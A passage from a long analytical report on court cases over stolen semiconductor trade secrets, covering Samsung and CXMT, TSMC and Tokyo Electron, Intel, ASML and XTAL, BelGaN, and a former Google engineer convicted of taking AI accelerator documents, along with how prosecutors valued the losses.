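CXMT had not commented on the December 2025 charges when Diep Anh reported them, and TechSpot's article on Jeon's testimony, *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026), includes no reply from the company. Prosecutors charged ten individuals, so CXMT has not had to answer the charges in court. Those cases appear to be still open. Legal experts quoted by TechSpot think Samsung could also take the testimony to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports of products made with stolen secrets.

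### SK Hynix and high-bandwidth memory

In the December 2025 charges, prosecutors also say that CXMT's cleanroom technicians illegally obtained SK Hynix's DRAM process through a subcontractor in June 2020. Chip makers therefore have to guard against leaks by subcontractors as well as by their own employees.

In a separate case, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month prison sentence for a former SK Hynix employee in August 2026. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that he leaked the secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, including at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit. The secrets concerned image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras, rather than memory chips, but the case fits the pattern of employees taking secrets when they change jobs.

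None of the charges over Micron's or Samsung's DRAM concerns HBM itself. A stolen DRAM recipe could help a company with making the memory chips in an HBM stack, but not with thinning, stacking and bonding them.

### How prosecutors valued the secrets

The figures in these cases measure different things, as the table shows.

| Amount | Who put it forward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million to $8.75 billion | US prosecutors, for the eight Micron secrets | Value to UMC and Jinhua, including research and other costs they avoided |
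| $700 million | Taiwanese prosecutors, against UMC | Gains they wanted UMC to give up |
| 1.6 trillion won ($1.08 billion) | Korean prosecutors, for Samsung's process | What Samsung spent on five years of research |
| 5 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) | Korean prosecutors | Samsung's estimated lost revenue in 2024 |
| At least tens of trillions of won | Korean prosecutors | Damage to the South Korean economy |

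The highest American valuation of the secrets is almost 22 times the lowest. Prosecutors had a legal reason to value them by the costs the defendants avoided, because US law allows a company to be fined up to three times that value. On the indictment's figures, the maximum fine would have been between $1.2 billion and $26 billion. UMC paid $60 million, which is 15% of the lowest valuation, but its plea covered one older secret instead of eight. President Trump repeated the highest valuation, rounded to $8.7 billion, in a speech to the United Nations in 2019.

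No court decided what Micron's secrets were worth. At the plea hearing, UMC's lawyer said there was a "great gulf and disparity" between the two companies' valuations, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The judge left compensation to Micron's civil lawsuit, which the companies later settled.

Avoided cost can overstate what a beneficiary gains. The latecomer in the earlier example avoided $7 billion of development costs but gained only $2.3 billion, because it would not have started the project at the full price. Avoided cost can also overstate the gain because the recipient of stolen files may still have to repeat many of the original experiments on its own machines.

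Samsung still has the process it spent 1.6 trillion won on. The estimate of lost revenue is a better measure of the harm, but it depends on how many chips CXMT would have sold without the leak. CXMT might have reached the same technology a few years later by hiring engineers and doing its own research, in which case Samsung's loss from the theft would end at that point. Lost revenue is also larger than lost profit, since Samsung would have had to pay to make the extra chips. The national figure is even rougher. Prosecutors supported it by noting that semiconductors account for 20.8% of South Korea's exports, which shows how important the industry is but not how much the theft cost.

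None of these figures shows whether the victims did less research afterwards. In the American indictment, prosecutors said that Micron's competitive advantage allows it to stay in business and keep developing new DRAM. This follows the standard argument that companies invest less in research when they can't keep the gains from it, but prosecutors did not have to prove it.

### Why Jinhua stalled and CXMT grew

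The stolen documents alone do not explain the difference well. Prosecutors describe step-by-step recipes in both cases, and the Micron files covered several generations and included the reasons for some of the changes. Judging by the documents, Jinhua's project had at least as much information to work with.

CXMT employed former Samsung engineers and managers, some for years, and put them in charge of development. Jinhua instead paid UMC to develop its process in Taiwan, so it depended on another company's engineers. UMC had its own business with American customers and suppliers to protect, and it suspended the partnership after the United States took action against Jinhua.

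Enforcement also came at an earlier stage in the Jinhua case than in the CXMT case. Taiwanese investigators searched UMC about a year after the project began, and Micron sued in December 2017. By UMC's account, Jinhua received its first process in September 2018, the month of the American indictment. Soon afterwards the US Commerce Department cut Jinhua off from American equipment by putting it on the Entity List, which bars foreign companies from receiving US technology without a licence. Korean prosecutors indicted Kim in January 2024, when CXMT was already mass-producing the DRAM, according to a later statement by their colleagues.

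The courts did not stop Jinhua, which was acquitted more than five years after the Commerce Department restricted exports to it. Those restrictions and the loss of its partner would have hurt even a company with entirely lawful technology, so Jinhua's failure is weak evidence that stolen recipes are useless. If the judge was right to doubt that Jinhua ever misappropriated Micron's data, the company may not even have tried to use stolen recipes.

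The court record supports the claim that people took Samsung's recipe and that CXMT received it. It does not show how much later CXMT would have started production without the recipe, or how much of the company's growth came from state funding, lawful hiring and its own engineers. TechSpot reports that CXMT's output has risen from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers in a few years, an increase that also required a great deal of equipment.

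The dates prosecutors give suggest that CXMT needed years to get the process working, even with the copied recipe and some of the people who knew how to follow it. Prosecutors say CXMT took seven years from its founding to mass-produce this generation of DRAM, while Samsung spent five years developing it. Samsung started with decades of experience and working factories, whereas CXMT had to build a company and a fab at the same time.

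## Court cases on advanced manufacturing and equipment: TSMC and ASML

Jinhua and CXMT were newcomers trying to catch up in an established market. TSMC and ASML lead their markets, so anyone who steals their secrets could learn how the newest chips are made. The people accused of trying to steal them have had links to Japanese, American and Chinese companies.

The evidence ranges from final criminal convictions to an investigation that had produced no charge by July 2026.

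| Owner of the secrets | Company that stood to gain | How far the case has gone |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (2-nanometre and A14 processes) | Tokyo Electron, Japan | Criminal convictions, the longest of them final since July 2026 |
| TSMC (21 documents) | A planned company in China | Indictment of one man in July 2026 |
| TSMC (details undisclosed) | Intel, United States | Criminal investigation and a civil lawsuit |
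| ASML (software) | XTAL, United States, and Dongfang Jingyuan, China | Civil judgment against XTAL |
| BelGaN (gallium nitride chips) | A company in China | One suspect in custody since May 2026 |

### Photographs of TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Tokyo Electron is one of the world's largest makers of chip-making equipment. Its products include etchers, which use plasma to remove the material that a printed pattern leaves exposed. A 2-nanometre process has many etching steps, and a chip maker tests machines for each one before choosing which to use in mass production. Switching machines later would mean readjusting the surrounding steps, so the chip maker has good reason to keep its choice. The chosen supplier can expect more orders as the customer expands, while a rejected supplier may have to wait until the next process generation for another chance.

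Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for TSMC's secrets, according to a Chinese-language report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*). Prosecutors said he wanted Tokyo Electron to improve its etchers and qualify them for TSMC's 2-nanometre line. TSMC began mass production on that node in late 2025, so it was still developing the process when he was collecting the material.

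*Taiwan takes aim at IP theft as it sharpens its defence stance* (Saunders, 2026) describes a meeting in August 2023 at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, where an engineer named Wu Ping-chun opened a file on a work laptop and let Chen Li-ming photograph the screen with a phone. In May 2025, Chen took more pictures at the home of another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who had opened a confidential file remotely.

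A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, photographed the material himself. He had no permission to use the database, so he borrowed the logins of colleagues who did not know what he was doing. He sent pictures to Chen Li-ming between May 2024 and June 2025, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). The leaked material included experimental results from the 2-nanometre process. These would be useful to an equipment maker because it otherwise learns how its machines perform only from what the customer chooses to share.

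TSMC splits knowledge of its processes among departments so that no employee can take all of it, but Chen Li-ming still collected pieces from three engineers. Photographing a screen avoids the traces that copying a file can leave. Korean prosecutors say the researcher in the CXMT case wrote out Samsung's recipe by hand for a similar reason.

Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko on 27 August 2025. They later charged Tokyo Electron because it had been responsible for supervising Chen Li-ming. Investigators had also found TSMC secrets on a Tokyo Electron hard drive, in a category that Taiwan treats as core national technology. This category covers manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, along with the gases, chemicals and equipment it requires. Prosecutors then brought further charges against Chen Li-ming and charged Chen Wei-chieh and Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee.

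Lu had deleted Chen Li-ming's pictures. The files later reappeared, for reasons that remain unclear. She then told Tokyo Electron, which informed the investigators. She admitted destroying evidence and received a 10-month suspended sentence.

Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court convicted all five people in April 2026. It sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison on five counts, Chen Wei-chieh to six years, Wu to three and Ko to two. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, which made their sentences final. Wu and Ko had not appealed, and Lu's appeal was still pending there.

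Chen Wei-chieh's sentence was three times as long as Ko's, partly because of the material he took, which the court said came from TSMC's 14-angstrom process (A14), the generation after 2 nanometres. That process was still in development, so a leak could reveal its methods years before any competitor could examine a finished chip.

These sentences are much harsher than the suspended ones in the Micron case, partly because Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to allow up to 12 years in prison for stealing core technology. 謝 reports that this was the first judgment under the amended provisions.

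### Tokyo Electron's penalty and the harm to TSMC

The court found that Chen Li-ming passed on the secrets to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids, but Judge Chang Ming-huang said Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to AP. Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee involved in the case. In April 2026 it said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found any involvement by the organisation.

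That is compatible with its conviction, which rested on a failure to supervise. It remains unclear how far the secrets spread inside the company. In August 2025 Tokyo Electron said its investigation had not confirmed any leak of the confidential information. The hard drive makes that statement less reassuring, but it does not prove that the engineers who design the etchers ever used the information.

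AP reported that the company was fined NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but according to 謝, the court suspended the penalty for three years on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. TSMC's share equals less than four hours of its 2025 research spending. The payment is too small to compensate a company for losing a manufacturing lead, and the court did not need to decide whether TSMC had lost one. The main offences concern intent to use the secrets outside Taiwan, so prosecutors could prove them without showing that Tokyo Electron had won any orders.

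The commercial effect would differ from that of the DRAM cases. Samsung's recipe went to a competing memory chip maker, whereas Tokyo Electron does not make processors and wanted TSMC as a customer. If the photographs helped Tokyo Electron, the immediate losers would have been other makers of etchers, such as Lam Research in the United States, and TSMC might even have received a better machine.

TSMC would lose some of its lead if Tokyo Electron built what it had learned into machines for Samsung or Intel. A chip maker that no longer trusts its suppliers may also show them fewer test results, which could make it take longer to get new machines working. That delay would slow development of the next node, and estimates of what the stolen files were worth would not include it.

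### The 21 documents and the planned Chinese company

The second TSMC prosecution involves China, and Taiwan's courts had not announced a conviction by the end of July 2026. On 20 July prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager for copying 21 documents and asked for a seven-year sentence. Two days later a judge extended his custody by three months. CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026) names the defendant as Chen Chih-chien.

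Prosecutors charged one man, according to their press release, which is the best evidence and is reported by 謝 (2026) in *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年*. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026) and James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, also give the number as one. Charlene Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, published in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, gives it as four. The higher figure may come from the investigation, in which officials questioned three people and made enquiries about a fourth.

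Prosecutors came across the case while investigating a Hong Kong man, Ding Xiaohu, whom they suspected of building a spy network in Taiwan. They say Ding took orders from a Nanning office of the Chinese military's political department and travelled to Taiwan under cover of business and tourism. One of his recruits allegedly introduced him to Chen Chih-chien.

The prosecutors say that between May 2023 and February 2024, the two men planned to set up the China Semiconductor Materials Analysis Company (CSMAC) in China. Materials analysis means examining wafers and chips, often under electron microscopes, to find out what they contain and why some fail. Chen Chih-chien allegedly drafted a "Blue Ocean" plan for a Chinese chip-making base that would recruit Taiwanese engineers.

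Prosecutors say he copied TSMC's documents and studied them at home so that Ding's Chinese backers and technical experts would accept him as an authority on manufacturing processes and materials. By their account, the documents were partly a way to raise money, and the know-how would have come mainly from the engineers he hoped to hire.

TSMC noticed something wrong, investigated and recovered all the documents. Anyone who read them may still remember their contents, but there is no sign that the planned company ever used them. Even if a court convicts the defendant, the case will be closer to a failed theft than to CXMT's alleged use of Samsung's recipe, and it would be a poor explanation for any change in China's chip industry.

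Prosecutors closed the case against Ding because he has died. Since he cannot give his side, they must rely on seized evidence and other witnesses to prove the alleged link to the Chinese military.

### Lo Wei-jen and Intel

Lo Wei-jen was much more senior than anyone in the Tokyo Electron case. He helped bring TSMC's 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre nodes into mass production, according to Zafar (2026), *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel*. He left in July 2025 and became an executive vice-president at Intel, the American chip maker trying to win back the manufacturing lead it lost to TSMC. He had worked at Intel before joining TSMC in 2004.

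TSMC moved Lo from research to corporate strategy in March 2024 and alleges that he kept calling meetings with research staff to learn about technologies it was developing or planning. In November 2025 prosecutors opened an investigation under the National Security Act, searched his homes and took computers and hard drives. A court approved the seizure of his shares and property. TSMC sued him the same month for breaking trade-secret law and his non-compete agreement. *羅唯仁涉台積電「營業祕密」 工研院榮譽院士資訊全摘除* (陳 and 陶, 2026) also reports the lawsuit.

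Intel said it had no reason to believe that the allegations had merit. TSMC has not said publicly which secrets it thinks Lo took, since a precise description might itself reveal secrets. This makes the accusation hard for outsiders to assess. An executive in charge of strategy could have had a legitimate reason to call a meeting and ask researchers about future nodes. The seizures show that a judge thought the suspicion serious enough to freeze assets, but they are not a finding that Lo took anything.

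KaiChieh KJ Hsu, a judge in the national security division of Taipei's district court, told Saunders that the criminal case had made no progress as of July 2026. Prosecutors had not charged Lo. He was in the United States, and Taiwan can do little unless he returns or that country extradites him.

Saunders compares the accusation with an older TSMC case against a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC. An employee who managed TSMC's trade secret records left for SMIC in September 2001, after photocopying piles of documents from one of TSMC's most advanced plants the weekend before. TSMC sued in 2003 and later won a large settlement. The copying left a paper trail, but an executive who learned the same information in meetings might not leave one.

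Ming-yen Ho, a former TSMC employee and now a fellow at DSET, a think tank funded by Taiwan's government, doubts that one executive could know enough to move TSMC's manufacturing processes to Intel. Ho thinks the real damage comes when a person brings a whole team. This fits what happened at CXMT, which hired former Samsung engineers as well as managers. But a senior executive may know which approaches TSMC tried and abandoned, which could save a competitor time even without the people who ran the experiments.

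### ASML's software, XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan

The dispute over ASML concerns the software that prepares chip patterns for its lithography scanners, which print those patterns with light. The light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and spreads, blurring details smaller than its wavelength. Optical proximity correction compensates by changing the shapes on the mask, for example by thickening a corner, so that the blurred image matches the intended design. The software must predict how the light and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer will behave, then correct billions of shapes.

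In early 2014, Yu Zongchang, a former ASML employee, founded XTAL in Silicon Valley and Dongfang Jingyuan Electron in Beijing. Former ASML staff worked at XTAL, and ASML sued the company and several employees. It accused one engineer of taking two million lines of source code and sharing them with staff at XTAL and Dongfang. The case went to trial in California in 2018.

ASML's lawyer told the court that the two companies had worked together to obtain ASML's technology and transfer it to China. The lawyer also said Yu had founded both companies on the instructions of Han Jingyuan, head of the Chinese steel company China Oriental Group. Datenna, a Dutch firm that traces the ownership of Chinese companies, found that China Oriental's subsidiaries held more than half of Dongfang Jingyuan until 2019.

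The jury found against XTAL, and in 2019 the court ordered it to pay ASML $845 million. XTAL had gone bankrupt, so ASML had little chance of collecting most of the money. American authorities issued a warrant for Yu's arrest, but by then Yu was back in China.

This was a civil case, so ASML only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. The judgment established that XTAL misappropriated ASML's secrets. The court did not order Dongfang Jingyuan to pay, and the lawyer's claim of a plan to help China is one side's argument. In April 2019 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, rejected the suggestion that the company had been the victim of a national conspiracy and blamed a handful of employees. Wennink had a commercial reason to be tactful, because China was one of ASML's main markets.

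ASML became more worried as Dongfang Jingyuan grew. In its annual report for 2021, the company said that Dongfang Jingyuan, which was linked to XTAL, was marketing products in China that might infringe its intellectual property. ASML asked some customers not to help the firm, and said it had trouble getting answers to its enquiries. Dongfang Jingyuan says it complies with the relevant laws, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as malicious hype. No court has decided whether Dongfang Jingyuan's products contain ASML's code.

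Meanwhile, the Chinese government supported Dongfang Jingyuan. It granted the company a broad patent on proximity-correction software in 2019, and in 2021 the industry ministry named it a "little giant", a label for promising specialist firms that often brings new investment. By May 2023 the company was reportedly valued at 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and was considering a stock-market listing. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2024.

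Source code should be easier to reuse than a process recipe, because a copied program runs on any suitable computer. Proximity correction software still has to be calibrated with measurements from each customer's fab, so the buyer's engineers have to cooperate. Dongfang Jingyuan had a lawful research partner in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microelectronics institute, and potential customers in China who wanted a local supplier. These advantages make it hard to tell how much of its growth came from ASML's code, if any did. They also limited what ASML could achieve by winning in California, since the judgment closed XTAL but left Dongfang Jingyuan, its sister company, free to sell in China.

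Even with the software, China would need a working equivalent of ASML's scanners to print the finest patterns, and so far it has built only a prototype.

### The arrest at BelGaN

Belgian prosecutors suspect that a researcher moved chip technology to a company in China while holding a senior post at BelGaN, a factory in Oudenaarde that made gallium nitride chips. These chips switch and convert electrical power with little waste and are used in chargers and power supplies. They do not perform an AI accelerator's calculations, but the servers that house accelerators need efficient power supplies.

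Police arrested the 52-year-old, a dual Belgian and Chinese national, at Brussels Airport on 10 May 2026 as he was about to fly to Beijing. Prosecutors made the case public only on 7 September (Stan, 2026, *Belgium's last chip fab was bought, mirrored, then closed*). They were investigating him for espionage, taking part in a criminal organisation, misusing company assets and unlawfully disclosing trade secrets. He denied the accusations. Prosecutors were also looking for a second suspect.

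Prosecutors say he was a director of a Chinese company in a similar business while he worked for BelGaN. The Chinese company was set up a few months after he joined BelGaN, with money from a Chinese investment fund. Being a director of both companies would suggest a conflict of interest, but prosecutors need more than that to prove that anyone passed on secrets. In September, investigators were still examining the storage devices they had seized.

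The case is complicated because Chinese investors had bought BelGaN in 2022, and an owner can often move technology between its companies, subject to export rules and the interests of creditors. Whether the alleged transfer was theft may depend on who approved it and what BelGaN got in return.

BelGaN went bankrupt in July 2024, almost two years before the arrest. The alleged leak may not have caused the bankruptcy, since a chip factory can run out of money for many other reasons. If the prosecutors are right, Belgium lost the know-how as well as the factory, and the firm no longer exists to change its research spending in response.

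### When the beneficiary is an ally

Countries that cooperate on export controls and defence still compete to make chips. The most serious convictions over TSMC's leading-edge processes involve secrets taken for a Japanese company, and the highest-ranking suspect works for an American one. Most political debate about stolen chip technology concerns China, and the CXMT, XTAL and CSMAC cases all have Chinese links.

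Japan, like the United States, wants more advanced manufacturing at home, and it is paying Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, to build a 2-nanometre fab. No court has found that TSMC's secrets reached Rapidus, and the Tokyo Electron judgment concerned sales to TSMC. But a new 2-nanometre fab lacks knowledge of leading-edge etching methods, so Japan could gain from a theft that its government had nothing to do with.

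The American government has a more direct interest in Intel, because it acquired a 10% stake in the company in 2025. If Lo did take TSMC's secrets and Intel used them, which nobody has shown, the theft would benefit a company that the United States partly owns and regards as central to its domestic chip development. The United States already receives some of TSMC's technology by agreement, through the fabs in Arizona, where TSMC decides what to build and keeps the profit. If its secrets were stolen, TSMC would have no control over which technology was taken and would not be paid for it.

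For TSMC's investment decisions, the recipient's nationality matters less than its ability to compete. The loss of income in the earlier worked example would be the same whether the rival was in Shanghai or Arizona. Intel may be a more dangerous recipient than a Chinese firm. It has experienced engineers and can buy ASML's most advanced scanners, which Chinese firms cannot, so it could use a leading-edge recipe sooner.

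If the leak happened only once, however, it could push TSMC to research harder to stay ahead of a stronger Intel (the escape-competition effect), which would help the industry and perhaps Taiwan.

Taiwan's government also regards TSMC's lead as part of its defence against China. An ally that can make the same chips at home might have less at stake in a war over the island. But Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and support, which makes it awkward to pursue an Intel executive. Saunders thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to extradite Lo while it is so eager for Intel to catch up.

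Taiwan is therefore better able to punish engineers within its borders than an executive abroad. Ho thinks that in practice the law now discourages junior staff, but not senior staff, from changing jobs. If so, it could slow the lawful movement of engineers between TSMC and its suppliers, which need people who understand how a fab works, while doing little to stop the executives who know most about the next node.

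## Court cases on AI processor design: Google and Huawei

Most of the secrets in the Micron, Samsung and TSMC cases concerned manufacturing. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about how an AI accelerator works and how to join thousands of them into one supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing the documents and of doing so to benefit China's government. Seven months later the judge threw out the conviction for acting to benefit China's government but let the theft conviction stand.

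### What Ding copied from Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied material from them between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted it into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The Wire China reports testimony from a Google security official that the pasting removed details such as the author and the source folder, which the company's monitoring software relied on to detect leaks.

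Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets and sorted those into seven categories. Three covered the TPU: the specifications of the chip's main components, including its links to HBM and to other TPUs; the design and performance of the machines that hold the chips; and the software that runs them. Two covered the machines and software Google built around the GPUs it buys from another company. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data between machines, along with its software and a chip component Google designed for it.

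These documents describe designs in detail, but the indictment doesn't mention a netlist or a layout, so a rival would still have had to design the circuits. The rival could have learned which choices Google made and how well they performed, which might have saved an experienced design team some expensive experiments.

Prosecutors listed Google's safeguards in the indictment to show that the company had taken reasonable steps to keep its secrets, though some of the safeguards failed. One was an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and laptop appeared to be in different places. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make him appear present, and Google did not catch the mismatch at the time. The jury still convicted Ding of theft, so it must have accepted that Google's precautions were reasonable.

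### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies without success. One of them worried that Google's staff might not adapt elsewhere because its systems were so self-contained. In the month the uploads began, Ding spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. In June 2022, Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

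That August, Yuan asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job. His answer is close to the legal distinction between trade secrets and general skill, and it suggests he knew he was not free to take the documents he had been copying since May.

By early 2023 the two men planned to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They pitched the plan to three large investment firms, but none invested. According to their consultant, one of the firms, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on the implementation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible.

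Ding left Rongshu in April and founded Zhisuan, which proposed to make a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips. Prosecutors say that to get Zhisuan into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, he gave a false email address for a Google vice-president as a reference and submitted a video presenting Google's technology as his own. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that he had built Google's platform of tens of thousands of processors and would replicate and upgrade it. A MiraclePlus affiliate invested in Zhisuan in return for a 7% stake.

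Google learned of the presentation from a tip in late December. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. FBI agents searched his house the day before the flight.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. The 2025 indictment raised this to seven, one for each category of secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage covering the same categories. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found him guilty of all 14 counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

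For the theft counts, the intended beneficiary could be Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, but the espionage counts required a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors therefore pointed to his dealings with Chinese state organisations in late 2023. According to Ding, Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had discussed investing 10 million yuan in Zhisuan. He listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer. In December he applied to a government programme that recruits talent from abroad, writing that his work would help China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

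Judge Vince Chhabria had allowed the espionage charges against Ding to go to trial. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he rejected the argument that a foreign government must have sponsored the theft or that the thief must have handed over the secrets. But he also ruled that the benefit had to go to the Chinese government, not just to China as a country or to Ding himself. He doubted that Ding meant to benefit the state rather than profit from an opportunity it was offering.

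After the trial, the main problem for the prosecution was timing. Ding had finished uploading the files by early May 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state bodies began in September. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors argued that Ding could have planned from the start to work with state bodies, and that the theft continued until December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his personal computer. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft.

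On 29 June the judge refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his view that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with China's government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. At most, by late 2023, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

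Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the court that prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences arguing that Ding meant to benefit China when he downloaded the files. Prosecutors who made that argument might win another case with the same facts. But Chhabria's remark about making money applies regardless of timing. A thief who wants to sell to the state does not necessarily want to help it, even if the sale would give the state a better supercomputer.

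The distinction matters a great deal in court but much less for domestic chip development. A private start-up with stolen designs could help China's chip industry as much as a state laboratory. China's government could attract such start-ups without asking anyone to steal, by offering grants, contracts and posts to engineers who return with useful knowledge. Ding cited national AI policies in his presentations to investors, so he seems to have understood this opportunity. An American conviction for ordinary theft is therefore weak evidence of how far a foreign state's policies encouraged the theft.

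### The sentence and the appeal

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Staying under a year may matter to a foreign citizen, since US immigration law is much harsher on people sentenced to a year or more for theft. Ding must also pay a fine and compensate Google for its losses, which the court put at a little under $190,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. Both figures are far below the legal maximum.

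Ding's sentence is far shorter than the longest ones in the Samsung and TSMC cases, in which the secrets reached another company. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing his conviction in October. The United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him that same month, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

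### Whether anyone used the documents

The trial produced no evidence that anyone built a chip from Google's documents. Prosecutors did not show that Ding sent them to anybody or opened them after the uploads. The closest thing to a disclosure was the video, which a MiraclePlus executive watched. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and its main product would have been software for other companies' chips. The Justice Department says the evidence also showed that Ding wanted to work with state-controlled bodies on custom machine-learning chips, but he had not got beyond planning.

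Expert witnesses disagreed about what a more capable company could have done with the material. Prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor as they tried to show that Google's technology was secret and extremely valuable, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents.

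Both sides could be partly right, because documents that are not enough to reproduce a supercomputer may still help a company that already designs accelerators. Its engineers can compare Google's choices with their own. Zhisuan had no such engineers. Ding's work at Google had been mostly on software, and one Chinese company had turned him down for lacking experience in GPU research. The theory of absorptive capacity predicts that he would have struggled to turn the documents into a chip, and Sinovation's doubts about his earlier plan support that prediction.

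The theft probably did little to weaken Google's reasons for designing chips. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) cites prosecutors' account that some of the stolen designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and reduce its dependence on Nvidia. A small company serving Chinese customers would have threatened neither aim. The documents could have done more harm if a large cloud company that designs its own chips had received them, but there is no evidence that one did. Ding's case belongs with the failed attempts in a study of how victims respond to theft, even though the law treats his theft as complete.

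### Former Google engineers and Iran

Another American case concerns processors for mobile devices. In February 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three Iranian engineers living in San Jose, California. Two are sisters who had worked at Google. The third, who worked at another technology company, is married to one of them. Prosecutors allege that the three took secrets about processor security, cryptography and other subjects, and moved files to personal devices, to one another's workplaces and to Iran.

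Prosecutors say the couple began photographing computer screens after Google became suspicious in 2023. The night before they travelled to Iran that December, the wife allegedly took about two dozen pictures of her husband's work screen, which showed his employer's secrets. The TSMC engineers used a similar method.

The February charges were conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. They did not include economic espionage, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to help Iran's government. Carrying files to Iran does not show who was meant to use them, and Ding's acquittal suggests that intent to help a government is hard to prove. Even if the allegations are true, a company in Iran would need a foreign fab to make a modern phone processor, and sanctions would make one hard to find.

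### Huawei as the victim

Chinese chip designers have also had secrets stolen. In 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted 14 people of stealing wireless chip technology from Huawei and sentenced them to up to six years in prison. The founder of the start-up involved, Zunpai, had worked at Huawei's HiSilicon unit. He set up the company in 2021 to develop Wi-Fi chips and attracted former colleagues with high salaries and shares.

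According to the police, recruits copied technical information by hand or took screenshots before they left Huawei. Investigators then compared Zunpai's chip with Huawei's technology and found 40 technical points that were more than 90% alike. Like the 98.2% match in the CXMT case, this figure came from the authorities and depends on which points they chose to compare. But it concerns a chip that the start-up had designed, and the Ding trial had no such evidence. The recruits had worked on Huawei's chips and could apply what they took, whereas Ding had documents about hardware he had not designed.

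Chinese authorities could also arrest Zunpai's founders and examine its product because, unlike the companies in the ASML case, Huawei and Zunpai were both in China.

Both companies were Chinese, so China lost no technology to another country. The theft could still have reduced domestic chip development by giving Huawei less reason to pay for new designs, although the start-up might also have increased competition and lowered prices for Wi-Fi chips, at least for a while. The convictions suggest that Chinese authorities now see harm in letting such copying go unpunished when the victim is a leading Chinese firm, but don't show that a foreign company would get the same protection in a Chinese court.

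## Reports on hacking of chip companies

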